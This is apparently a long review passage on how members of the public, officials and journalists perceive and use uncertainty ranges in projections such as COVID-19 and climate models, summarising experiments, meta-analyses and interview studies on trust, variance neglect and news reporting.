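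Later research has found similarly small effects. A study of COVID-19 statistics with more than 10,000 participants in 12 countries, summarised in Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, found that a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the numbers but not in their source, while vague wording reduced trust in both. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports two trials about glasses as protection against COVID-19. A margin of error combined with plain language made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, but the drop in the United States was much smaller and not statistically significant.

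*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies had found no effect individually. But many of the experiments were flawed. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 18 of the 28 included words such as "about" or "maybe" in texts that were supposed to contain no uncertainty. This could hide a real effect, because both groups of readers would have seen some hedging. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws, but so few studies could easily miss a small effect.

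Trust is also different from willingness to act. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite one study in which people were less willing to take environmental action when they saw the probability of extreme weather as a range, and another in which uncertainty in weather forecasts led people to take more suitable precautions. In the trials about protective glasses, a margin of error made participants less likely to say they would wear them. That can be a sensible response to an uncertain benefit, but a health minister may see it as a reason to leave out the range.

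### Disagreement, ignorance and chance

Forecasts lose more trust when experts contradict each other than when they agree on a range. Benjamin and Budescu tested this with 130 students in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*. The students read pairs of expert forecasts of sea-level rise and its effects on ports in southern California. Depending on the version, the two experts gave precise figures that conflicted, the same range, or different ranges. The students rated the precise but conflicting forecasts least favourably. They were not sensitive to whether the experts had used the same model or different ones.

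A second study varied how the experts' ranges fitted together. People rated ranges that overlapped, or that lay one inside the other, much as they rated agreement, but they rated ranges that were separate or only touched at the ends as disagreement. If one team projects a need for 900 to 1,100 hospital beds and another projects 1,300 to 1,500, they appear to contradict each other. If both had allowed for more uncertainty and published 700 to 1,400 and 1,000 to 1,800, readers might have seen them as broadly agreeing, so in this case a wider range could protect trust.

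People also explain disagreement in different ways. Benjamin and Budescu cite research by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people who knew less about the subject or had weaker number skills were more likely to blame incompetence. Those who knew more blamed bias and conflicts of interest, and those with stronger number skills blamed chance.

Reviews of the research support the distinction between disagreement and imprecision. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found no study in which reporting scientific disagreement had a positive effect, whereas error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Later studies with larger samples found that ranges cause small drops in trust, so the review is slightly too favourable to them. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*,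 combined 43 articles and found that what they call epistemic uncertainty, roughly gaps in scientific knowledge, slightly improved credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while disagreement slightly reduced it (by 0.12).

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) found that trust also depends on whether a range appears to cover everything. Americans who read a prediction of sea-level rise trusted the scientists more when it included a best case and a worst case than when it had neither. A worst case alone did not have this effect. The gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges were unpredictable. This is a problem for scientists, because a range almost always leaves something out, and readers seem to trust them more when they don't mention it.

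People's preference for a range depends partly on whether they think an expert could know the answer. Rude, Fox and Hershfield, in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people to compare two financial advisers. One predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000, and the other predicted $5,000 to $7,000. Participants favoured the range more the more they saw the result as a matter of chance, and the single figure more the more they saw it as something that enough information would reveal. The pattern was similar for contractors' bids and climate projections, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

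In later experiments the researchers changed how people saw the uncertainty. For example, participants read articles that described court settlements either as knowable or as subject to chance, and those who read about chance leaned more towards ranges. An epidemic involves both chance and missing knowledge, so readers may judge the same range differently depending on which of these the modellers emphasise.

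The effect of acknowledging uncertainty also depends on what readers already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, tested statements about COVID-19 vaccines on about 600 Americans and statements about extreme weather on 1,001. Some participants read that there was no link between the vaccines and a form of facial paralysis, and others read that there was one. Each statement came with or without a verbal acknowledgement of uncertainty. The acknowledgement reduced people's trust in statements that fitted their beliefs and increased their trust in statements that contradicted them. This pattern held among both supporters and sceptics of the vaccines.

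Many studies may find no effect because a caveat lowers trust among people who agree with the evidence and raises it among those who don't, leaving the average almost unchanged. Van der Bles and colleagues looked for such a difference in their migration experiment and didn't find one, but Dries and colleagues think the messages may not have been controversial enough. A range may make a projection more credible to sceptical readers. Dries and colleagues cite a study in which Republicans in particular viewed climate scientists more favourably when projections included a 90% range instead of only the mean.

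### Politicians and alarming models

During a crisis, politicians often use a model's uncertainty to attack the model, and commentators often leave it out to make the danger sound greater. Kreps and Kriner (2020) studied both in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, with five survey experiments on more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. They measured support for using COVID-19 models to guide lockdowns and reopening, as well as support for science in general. Support for using a model is a more direct measure of whether people dismiss it than a rating of trust is.

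Criticism of COVID-19 models had more effect when it came from Democrats than from Republicans. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* (Dolan, 2020) reports that participants became less supportive of science after reading that some Democratic governors had questioned the models' accuracy. The same statement about Republican governors had little negative effect, and it increased support for the models among Democratic participants. A quotation from New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, disparaging the models reduced support for using them by 13%. Kriner's explanation is that people already expected Republicans to criticise the models, so they learned little when Republicans did.

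Messages that acknowledged uncertainty were less persuasive than messages that presented disaster as certain. According to *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a summary from Cornell University, catastrophic language increased support for using models by 21%, and most of the gain came from people with less scientific knowledge. Its example of such language was an article in *The Atlantic* that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice".

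The title of the Cornell summary therefore seems to contradict its main result. The evidence that trust erodes comes from other experiments in the set, in which people trusted science less after reading that scientists had revised their projections. Kreps and Kriner infer that alarm can win support at first and lose it later, when the numbers change. This is plausible, but they did not follow the same people from the alarm to the revision. Their results give politicians a short-term reason to stress the worst case, whether or not that is defensible.

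Kreps says leaders can acknowledge that models are uncertain simplifications without undermining confidence in science, and recommends that they do. Kreps and Kriner's experiments support this only in part, since stressing uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts. The experiments varied the speaker and the tone more than the numbers, so they do not show that people reject a model because its range is wide.

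### Trust after a miss

A single-figure forecast will almost always be at least slightly wrong. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) gave participants invented intelligence reports that stated the probability of an event either as one number or as a range. In hindsight, participants tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the report had given a range.

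This result may not apply to projected deaths or hospital beds. If an analyst says that the chance of an attack is between 20% and 40%, neither an attack nor its absence proves the range wrong. But if a modeller projects between 2,000 and 4,000 deaths, a toll of 6,000 is plainly outside the range.

In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults figures for the safety or effectiveness of an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Everyone in each group saw the same central estimate, but only some also saw a confidence interval, a range that the outcome could fall outside. The interval did not significantly reduce confidence in the figures or willingness to have the vaccine. The participants then read new results that were worse than the central estimate but just inside the interval. Those who had seen the interval reacted less negatively, both in their view of the vaccine and in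 their willingness to have it.

The researchers compare the interval to an insurance policy, but it gave only partial protection, and the test used an outcome that fell inside the interval. A narrower interval would have excluded that outcome. Wider intervals therefore offer more protection, although the experiment did not compare intervals of different widths.

Two other studies suggest that stating uncertainty, even without a range, can reduce the loss of trust when the evidence changes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, gave 800 people an invented announcement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the evidence later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had been open about uncertainty earlier. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues on vaccine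 efficacy. Trust in a government representative generally fell when the vaccine proved less effective than promised, but it fell less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty.

Yaniv and Foster's model also predicts that a forecaster who misses will lose less trust if the range was wide. They compare two estimates of the number of UN members, 120 to 140 and 130 to 132. The midpoints of both ranges miss the true figure of 159 by almost the same amount, but that error is about one and a half times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second. A listener who judges forecasters by the precision they claimed will judge the second much more harshly.

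These experiments test how people react to one wrong forecast, usually from an invented source. They can't show whether people stay patient with a government that has been wrong several times, or remember the caveat months later when a newspaper has repeated only the central figure.

### What width does

Few of these experiments separate the effect of a range's width from the effect of showing a range at all. Van der Bles and colleagues did so in their second experiment, where some participants saw the same unemployment figure with the original range (about 10% of the figure), one half as wide (about 5%) or one twice as wide (about 19%). Other participants read that the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

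The wider ranges and stronger wording did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. Trust in the source also did not fall steadily as the uncertainty increased. Average trust ratings, across both ranges and words, were 4.34 for the smallest uncertainty, 4.01 for the original and 4.23 for the largest. Only the difference between the smallest and the original was statistically significant.

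The experiment on news articles allows a rougher comparison. It gave a very wide range for the fall in unemployment, 17,000 to 215,000. Presenting this range with a central estimate of 116,000 reduced trust in the number by 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the much narrower ranges in the first experiment. This gives no sign that width has a large effect, but it can't prove that width has no effect, because neither drop was statistically significant and the texts differed in other ways.

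Readers in those experiments saw only one range and may not have known whether it was wide for that kind of number. Width had a clearer effect when people saw several ranges side by side. Rude and colleagues asked 199 participants to rate five people who had each estimated the total points in a basketball game. One said 203, and the others gave ranges, the narrowest being 200 to 205 and the widest 140 to 260. Participants preferred narrower answers when the estimators had already watched the game, but gave the best ratings to answers of medium width when the game was still to come.

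This fits earlier research on financial forecasts by Du and Budescu, which found that people considered moderately imprecise forecasts more credible than precise ones. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* attributes this to people expecting the precision of an estimate to match the subject. They would distrust a single figure for the average global temperature in 50 years, but also someone who had watched a game and could only say the teams scored between 140 and 260 points.

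The width of a range alone therefore seems to have little effect on newspaper readers' trust, partly because many of them don't notice it. It is mildly reassuring that readers rarely reject a projection because its range is wide, but this may also be a sign of variance neglect.

An official choosing between models is more like the participants who saw five estimates together. When projections from several teams appear together, the one with the narrowest range may seem to come from the most competent team, even if that team just left out more of the uncertainty. Some officials also call very wide charts useless.

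## Do policymakers take the width of a range into account?

Few researchers have tested how officials read ranges, and those who did mostly used the results of social programmes or projections of warming by 2100, without the pressure of an emergency. Interviews with people who worked on COVID-19 come closer to a real crisis, but they depend on what those people remember.

### How far a result should move a belief

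To say that officials neglect the width of a range, researchers need a standard for how much attention the width deserves. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, take theirs from Bayes' rule. People who already have an estimate and then see a new result should move part of the way towards it. The share of the distance they should move is

k = prior variance / (prior variance + result variance)

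Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance describes how unsure people were beforehand, and the result variance describes how imprecise the new result is.

Suppose an official expects a school programme to have no effect on enrolment, with a variance of 4, so the official is about 95% sure that the effect lies between −4 and 4 percentage points. A study then finds a rise of 10 points. If the result has a variance of 1, its 95% interval is about 8 to 12 and k is 4/5, so the official's estimate should move to 8. If the variance is 16, the interval is about 2 to 18 and k is 4/20, so the estimate should move only to 2.

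An official who ignored width would give the same answer in both cases. Variance neglect is a milder error in which the answers differ by less than they should, for example 6 and 4 instead of 8 and 2. An official who makes this error trusts the imprecise study too much and the precise one too little.

Under the same formula, officials should mostly keep their earlier view when a projection's range is extremely wide, because k is then close to zero. But this is good advice only if they are realistic about how little they knew before. If the official in the example had wrongly put the prior variance at 1, the imprecise study would have moved the estimate by only 0.6.

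### Development officials

Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, 180 of them at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where government staff spend about a week designing an evaluation with researchers. They surveyed another 152 at the two banks' headquarters in Washington and 68 by video call. Policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, made up 21% of the participants. Another 40% were practitioners from the banks and aid agencies, and 39% were researchers.

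Participants used sliders to spread probability over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies and repeated the exercise. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than each person's estimate, and whether the results came with narrow intervals, wide intervals or none. They calculated the k each person had used by comparing the answers before and after.

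Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Across the three groups, people gave more weight to good news than to bad. In an analysis that allowed for mistakes in using the sliders, k, the measure of this weight, was 0.17 higher for good news. In a stricter analysis, the difference was 0.08 or less and not statistically significant.

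The evidence for variance neglect is weaker. Vivalt and Coville compared each person's k with the k implied by Bayes' rule, and checked whether the gap differed between narrow and wide intervals. Only one of the three versions of this test gave a statistically significant result. That version left out everyone whose k was below 0 or above 1, meaning people who had moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Only 55% of the answers fell between those limits, so the data were very noisy.

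They also estimated that the typical participant treated the variance of a new result as about 1 lower than it was. In the earlier example, this would move the official's estimate to almost 10 after the precise study and to 2.1 after the imprecise one. Those answers are further apart than the correct 8 and 2, so this is evidence that people are overconfident in new results in general, not that they treat precise and imprecise results alike.

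Vivalt and Coville then simulated how participants' estimates would change after six new studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics. The typical participant would have a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points of someone who followed Bayes' rule, and would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on these figures, but they worry that officials who become too sure after a few imprecise early results may hardly respond to better ones later. This concern applies to epidemics too.

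Participants took width into account when they allocated money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a real sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Some saw results for cash transfers with intervals of 2 points either side, and others saw intervals of 5 points. The wider intervals cut the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36%, and increased the share for research by 5.7 points. Raising the estimated effects by one point added 7.1 percentage points to the share for cash transfers. Vivalt and Coville roughly calculate that the cut would have been 14.5 points if people had read the wide intervals correctly, but that figure relies on the same estimate of how much people underrated the variance.

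Unlike a minister in a crisis, these participants had chosen to attend a workshop on evidence or worked at a development bank, and they typically spent half an hour on the survey. They were judging familiar types of programme, and nobody would die if they misjudged one. Vivalt and Coville argue that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in the sample. This is a good reason to study such people, but it also means a minister may see only the part of a range that a briefer chose to mention.

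### Sample sizes and quartiles as remedies

Vivalt and Coville ran further experiments with 877 online workers to find out why people neglect width. The workers received 100 tokens and said how many they would pay to see a study's result before guessing a programme's effect. A precise result is worth much more than an imprecise one, because it improves the guess more. Vivalt and Coville described each result's precision as a 95% interval, the equivalent 99% interval or a sample size. The table shows the average number of tokens workers offered for three of the seven levels of precision.

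| How the offer described precision | Most precise (95% interval 5.3 points wide) | In between (9.8 points) | Least precise (14.3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a Bayesian would pay | 39.8 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| 95% interval | 22.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Equivalent 99% interval | 24.0 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 18.6 | 14.6 |

The clearest evidence of variance neglect in the study is how little more people offered for the best result than for the worst. A Bayesian would have paid about 35 tokens more, but people who saw 95% intervals offered only 5 more. The difference rose to 11 when people saw sample sizes. People also paid more for 99% intervals than for 95% intervals that contained the same information, which suggests that many didn't understand what the percentage meant.

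However, the workers were not officials. The remedy also suits surveys and trials better than epidemic models. A trial with 5,000 people is more precise than a similar one with 50, but quoting the number of runs behind a projection could make a poor model look reliable.

Vivalt and Coville tested another remedy on the officials and researchers, using a warm-up question about temperature. One group saw only an estimate, and a second also saw a confidence interval. A third group saw the interquartile range as well, which contains the middle half of the values, and a fourth saw all of this plus the highest and lowest values. Adding the confidence interval alone made little difference, but people moved further towards the new information when they also saw the interquartile range. That is useful if an audience is ignoring evidence, but less so if it already trusts new results too much. Vivalt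 and Coville do not claim that the people who moved further were more accurate.

### Local and federal officials in the United States

A larger experiment supports the idea that officials focus on the size of an effect and pay little attention to how precise the estimate is. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programme evaluations (*What policymakers want*, 2026). The researchers randomly varied 15 details in each evaluation and asked participants which programme, if either, they would recommend.

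Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points, and a statistically significant result added 4.2. Officials also rated a study's methods as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, even if nothing else about it had changed.

The small influence of sample size is not enough to show neglect, because a bigger sample should make a good result more convincing and a bad one more damning, and the two can cancel out in an average. The stronger evidence is that Spohn and colleagues found that large effects carried much the same weight whatever the other details were. An official who took precision into account would have given a large effect more weight when it came from 5,000 people than when it came from 20.

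This evidence comes from the 0.7% of 227,721 officials who responded to the researchers' email. Only 2.5% of respondents held elected office. The tables also covered political support, cost and staffing, and a busy manager may be sensible to look at those before statistical significance. A minister makes similar trade-offs, but usually has an adviser who can point out when a study is as small as 20 participants.

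Officials may also respond too weakly to information because they find it hard to use. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees the most they would pay for various invented programmes. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When a programme's impact doubled, measured by how many people it helped and for how long, the amount they would pay rose by only about 26%.

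Showing two similar programmes side by side raised that figure to about 50%. A calculator that worked out the annual cost per person, using only numbers the officials already had, raised it to about 44%. Toma and Bell conclude that part of the problem was the difficulty of turning evidence into a value, because neither aid would have helped if officials were simply uninterested in impact. They did not vary the precision of the evidence. But judging what a wide interval implies for a budget is at least as hard as multiplying people by years, so difficulty could also explain some variance neglect.

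### Climate negotiators in Paris

The officials closest to high-level decisions took part in an experiment at COP21, the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers there, about half of them negotiators, including eight heads of delegations (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, 2017). For comparison, they repeated the experiment with European business students who were rehearsing a climate negotiation. The article gives the number of students as 140 in the main text but 113 in the methods section.

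Each person first gave the probabilities that, if countries kept their pledges, warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3°C, between 3 and 4°C, or above 4°C. Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. They then described a specific path for global emissions, showed the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that emissions followed that path.

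Nineteen percent of the policymakers adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. Most of those who moved did so only a little. The average gap between a policymaker's probabilities and the models' shrank from 0.41 to 0.32 on the researchers' measure of distance. The students started with similar views but moved further, and 25% of them adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly.

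Bosetti and colleagues argue that people who are not climate scientists, and have no private information about the models, should simply adopt the models' figures. That standard is demanding because thirty models can share the same errors, so the real uncertainty may be wider than the differences between them. Vivalt and Coville's standard allows for what each person believed beforehand, so a well-informed negotiator might be right to move only part of the way toward the models' figures. Because the standards differ, the two experiments do not contradict each other, even though one finds that officials trust new results too much and the other that they trust them too little.

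#### Why they moved so little

Policymakers may have moved so little toward the models' projections because they were too confident in their own estimates. They rated their confidence at 5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4 for the students. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones kept their estimates further from the projections. Confidence made no difference among negotiators, so it can't explain why they moved even less than their colleagues.

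Negotiators may instead have hesitated to give figures that conflicted with their country's position. People from vulnerable countries and emerging economies initially gave higher probabilities of warming above 4°C, which might reflect their governments' arguments in the talks. But the estimates of policymakers from those countries stayed further from the models' projections whether or not they were negotiating. Some may have let their motives affect how they read the projections, as members of the public sometimes do, but they may also have sincerely disagreed with them.

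The policymakers may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. Suppose the models give a 70% chance of 2 to 3°C if emissions follow the stated path. A negotiator accepts this, but thinks there is only an even chance that emissions will follow that path, and a 20% chance of 2 to 3°C if they don't. If the negotiator gives the overall chance, 45%, they will appear to have ignored the models, when they have actually treated a projection as a forecast. Experts who spend their working lives judging whether governments will keep their promises can easily make this mistake.

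Bosetti and colleagues could not determine which of these explanations was right. The distinction matters for a pandemic because each explanation calls for a different response. Better charts might help someone who doesn't understand the range, but they won't help a minister who understands it and doubts that the public will follow the rules the modellers have assumed.

#### What showing every model changed

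The researchers showed each participant one of three versions of the chart, chosen at random. The first showed a box containing the central 90% of the models' estimates, with a line at the mean. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third showed a dot for every model.

Policymakers were more likely to move towards the models' probabilities when the chart showed a dot for every model. This held for each level of warming except above 4°C, where that chart did no better than the others. The result is promising for a change that costs nothing, but it is not firm. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers counted how often people moved closer, but not on other measures, such as the overall distance from the models. The students showed no effect.

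All three charts showed the same range, so the experiment can't show whether policymakers would have moved further with a narrower one. The participants also had years of experience with the subject, and they were not making a decision based on their answers. A health minister facing a new virus has less prior knowledge and so should usually move further towards the evidence, but may not do so in practice.

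### What officials wanted during COVID-19

Many modellers and officials complained about wide ranges when they described their work during the pandemic. For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling* (2025), Hadley, Rich and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 12 countries and Hong Kong between April 2023 and May 2024. Fifteen were modellers and 12 were scientific advisers or policymakers, including four senior figures in government.

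Wide confidence intervals confused decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China, who often asked for "actionable estimates" and an explanation of what the results meant for policy. (The study does not list mainland China among its countries, so that detail may be second-hand.) Advisers in New Zealand spoke of "crayon diagrams", whose uncertainty was so wide that someone could have drawn them with a crayon. One interviewee thought that calculating confidence intervals for predictions was important to academics but not to policy.

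Officials also focused on the central estimate when they had one. Many modelling groups responded by leaving it out. "We refused to show anyone a median!" one interviewee said. A French team emphasised the lower and higher estimates instead. Modellers in New Zealand settled on showing 10 to 15 individual trajectories from within the band, which they thought conveyed the possible variation better than a single curve.

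During the Delta wave, South Korean modellers showed the government several estimates. The government found them hard to interpret and responded, "We are going up or going down?" The modellers then showed best-estimate curves for the Omicron wave. This probably made the charts easier to discuss, but the study does not report whether it led to better decisions.

Australian modellers also showed policymakers a sample of trajectories, and with regular use the policymakers learned to notice when uncertainty was higher than usual. This is one of the few signs in these studies that officials pay attention to changes in width. It also points to a weakness of the experiments, in which most participants saw an unfamiliar chart or table once, whereas a minister who sees the same chart every week has a chance to learn what a normal range looks like.

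Hadley and colleagues also collected more general advice on charts:

- Keep the design simple and use the same format and colours every week.
- Use the same vertical scale for scenarios that readers will compare.
- Draw a line at a meaningful limit, such as the number of intensive care beds, and give the probability of exceeding it.
- Give some uncertainty as numbers in the text, such as a range for total hospital admissions over six months.
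- Mark recent data in grey if reports are still coming in.
- Use familiar quantities. Policymakers in Uganda and the UK understood the time it takes for cases to double more easily than the reproduction number.

Most of this is sensible, but the interviewers asked what had seemed to work and did not test whether a chart improved understanding. In three countries they interviewed only modellers, so some of the evidence about what policymakers wanted comes from modellers who were trying to meet their needs. Hadley and colleagues call for surveys that measure understanding directly.

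Other studies suggest that officials' attitudes depend on where they work. Most of the Tanzanian health decision-makers interviewed for *Optimizing data visualization for reproductive, maternal, newborn, child health, and nutrition* said that policymakers had a very limited understanding of confidence intervals, which the interviewees described as an "academic" concept. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 143 people from 46 countries, most of whom had taken part in policy discussions about COVID-19. In high-income countries, 72% of those who answered said that an explicit statement of uncertainty increased their confidence in a forecast, compared with 23% (only 3 of 13 people) in low-income countries.

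The high figure in rich countries is evidence against a general dislike of uncertainty. But Christen and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks, which probably brought in many people who were used to models, and they did not capture the views of politicians well. In their interviews, people in poorer countries put more weight on who had made a forecast and whether an expert could explain it. Both are reasonable concerns when the underlying data are poor or a foreign team has made the forecast without consulting anyone locally.

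### Ignored or resented?

The experiments mostly suggest that officials pay too little attention to a range's width, but the interviews describe officials who noticed it and found it a nuisance. The same person can do both. In Vivalt and Coville's study, the participants who showed some sign of overlooking width when revising their beliefs also gave less money to programmes with wide intervals.

Officials who resent being given a range may even ignore it, asking the modellers for their best estimate and then planning around that figure as if it were certain. The South Korean government reasonably asked whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking. But if the modellers thought it could go either way, a single curve hid that uncertainty, which was the most important thing they knew.

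Interviews and experiments are also good at finding different problems. Interviewees can describe a chart that caused an argument, but not an uncertainty band that nobody noticed, so interviews will tend to miss neglect. Participants in an experiment have agreed to look at the evidence and answer questions about it, and can't throw the report away or ask for another model, so experiments will tend to miss dismissal.

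Some of the complaints may be about whether a range settles a decision rather than how wide it is. Suppose a hospital with 1,300 beds must decide whether to open an emergency ward. A projected demand of 2,000 to 8,000 beds is an extremely wide range, but the hospital needs the ward at every value in it. A range of 1,200 to 1,400 is narrow but leaves the question open. An official who ignores the width of the first range will still be right to open the ward, but might choose the wrong size.

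One policymaker told Christen and colleagues that the issue was usually "a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests. If most decisions are like this, officials need to know whether a range crosses the point at which they would act differently. None of the experiments on officials varied this separately from width, so it is still hard to say how much of officials' apparent neglect of width is a mistake and how much is a sensible disregard for detail that would not change the decision.

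### Explaining the range again

In government, the person who decides may never see the original range. Modellers explain their results to an adviser, who explains them to a senior official, who explains them to a minister. Hadley and colleagues call this "re-translation". Several of their interviewees judged a chart partly by whether a non-modeller could explain it to the next person, especially in large countries with many levels of government.

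A central estimate is easier to repeat than a 90% band around a conditional projection, which takes several sentences and a careful speaker to explain. Some advisers therefore described the results in words, saying that a region's infections would be high, medium or low, or explaining what would happen under particular conditions. Others told officials to look at the shape of the curve and at the best and worst cases, instead of the exact height of the peak. This still conveys a range, but it also lets the next person who passes on the results choose either extreme.

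Every participant in the experiments on officials saw the evidence directly. Outside the experiments, a minister who seems to have ignored the width of a range may have received only a single number.

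## How do journalists report projections that come with a range?

Most people learn about projections from the news, after a journalist has decided how much of the range to report. Few researchers have followed a range from a model to a headline, but studies of news coverage and interviews with journalists and chart makers show several points at which ranges get lost.

### From the model to the headline

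Journalists sometimes have no range to report because their source publishes only a single figure. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the record of a colloquium session, the economist Charles Manski gives the example of the US Congressional Budget Office, which publishes single-figure estimates of how proposed laws would affect the budget over ten years, with no measure of uncertainty. He speculates that its analysts know they should add ranges but may believe that members of Congress can't cope with them.

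Sharp, Forde and colleagues (2021), in *Irish Media Coverage of COVID-19 Evidence-Based Research Reports From One National Agency*, examined how the Irish media covered nine reports that a health agency had publicised in four press releases between April and July 2020. They coded 488 broadcast, print and online items phrase by phrase. The coverage was selective but mostly did not misrepresent the findings, and quotations from the researchers came largely from the press releases. Of the items, 214 discussed a release on whether children spread the virus, but only 16 discussed one that announced a set of reports without giving their findings.

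A press officer who leaves out a range therefore probably keeps it out of most coverage too. This is an inference, because the Irish reports reviewed evidence or analysed past deaths rather than making projections.

Suppose a team projects that a region will need 400 to 1,600 hospital beds, with a central estimate of 1,000. The press release gives the figure as "up to 1,600", the headline gives 1,600, and the full range appears near the end of the article or not at all. Three weeks later, new data change the range to 300 to 1,100 and the central estimate to 700. The new central estimate is well inside the old range, so the team has not contradicted itself. But anyone who read only the headlines has seen the number fall from 1,600 to 700, and may conclude that the modellers got it badly wrong.

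Other outlets then repeat the figure. In the Tow Center's *Predictive journalism* (2022), Elliott Morris, a data journalist who worked on *The Economist*'s election model, estimated that probably hundreds of articles a day covered the main forecasts and poll averages during an election season. *The Economist* showed the uncertainty prominently in its charts, but the page opened with each candidate's chance of winning, and casual readers may never scroll further. Morris attributed the placement to demand within the organisation, because "the predictions do best on our attention metrics".

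### How often does uncertainty appear?

Charts rarely show uncertainty, even when specialists make them. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts in 121 articles that leading data publishers, including *The Economist*, FiveThirtyEight and the OECD, put online in February 2019. In 449 of the charts, the data were meant to support conclusions beyond the numbers shown. Only 14 of those (3%) showed uncertainty, either with something like an interval or by showing the spread of the raw data. Hullman did not separate projections from other data such as survey results, so the share for projections may differ.

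In *Predictive Data Stories*, Fechner and Pentzold (2025) went through 2,644 pieces of data journalism, mainly from the United States, Britain and Germany, and found 150 that dealt with the future in the title, subtitle or first paragraph. They sorted these by how many futures each presented.

| What the story presents | Number of stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One future | 59 | *The Guardian* on how the world's population might grow until 2100 |
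| Two contrasting futures | 34 | *Der Spiegel* on the spread of COVID-19 with and without distancing |
| Several similar projections that support one trend | 57 | The Pudding on when whales and dolphins will die out in US captivity |

In 39% of the stories, readers saw only one future. Such a story can still include an uncertainty band, so 39% is not the share that left out the range. Stories with several projections often used the agreement between them to make a trend look more certain. The researchers settled on the categories by discussion and did not calculate how well their separate judgements agreed.

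The stories that presented one future usually put the data and methods at the end, while those that presented two included them in the main text. This is probably because readers can't understand why two curves differ without knowing what each one assumes.

During the first months of COVID-19, many stories contrasted two projected epidemic curves. *Flatten the Curve* (Pentzold, Fechner and Zuber, 2021) found that data journalists mostly drew the epidemic as a single bell-shaped wave. They argue that comparing sources helped readers engage with the variety of projections and their uncertainty. But the single wave was a strong assumption. Many countries went on to have several waves, and readers could not have seen that possibility in a band around one bell curve.

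The best data journalists convey uncertainty in many ways. The Tow Center report analysed 81 predictive pieces from 17 outlets and found methods including intervals, labels such as "very likely" and sets of scenarios. One *New York Times* article compared five forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and explained how their assumptions differed. NPR and *The Washington Post* simulated imaginary diseases instead of forecasting COVID-19, which NPR said involved too many unknowns. Nearly half of the 81 pieces came from *The Economist* and FiveThirtyEight, and the sample favoured outlets known for this work, so the report does not show how common these methods are across the press.

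Comparing many models can also mean checking each one less closely. Micah Cohen, FiveThirtyEight's managing editor, said that staff check the methods when a project relies on one or two outside models, but check only whether each source is worth including when a project brings together fifteen.

*Welcome to the era of vague news* (Gal and Geiger, 2022) is the broadest of these studies on everyday news. It catalogued the kinds of statistical content in 300 items about the pandemic, which Australia's ABC, CNN, *The Sun* and the Israeli site Ynet published between 15 March and 15 July 2020. Many items reported predictions from models, often with explicit references to error. Numerous items gave different predictions of the same thing, such as expected deaths, and some explained the assumptions behind the difference.

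One article from the ABC, a general news outlet, explained a widening range well. It said the margin of error in Australia's modelling was growing, "but that's actually a good thing", because falling case numbers left the modellers with less data.

Gal and Geiger found that the text usually carried the main message and that charts were seldom the focus. In this kind of coverage, the wording of one sentence may matter more than the design of an uncertainty band. Gal and Geiger did not report how many items mentioned uncertainty, and a count would not have been representative because they chose the items deliberately, taking about half from lead stories.

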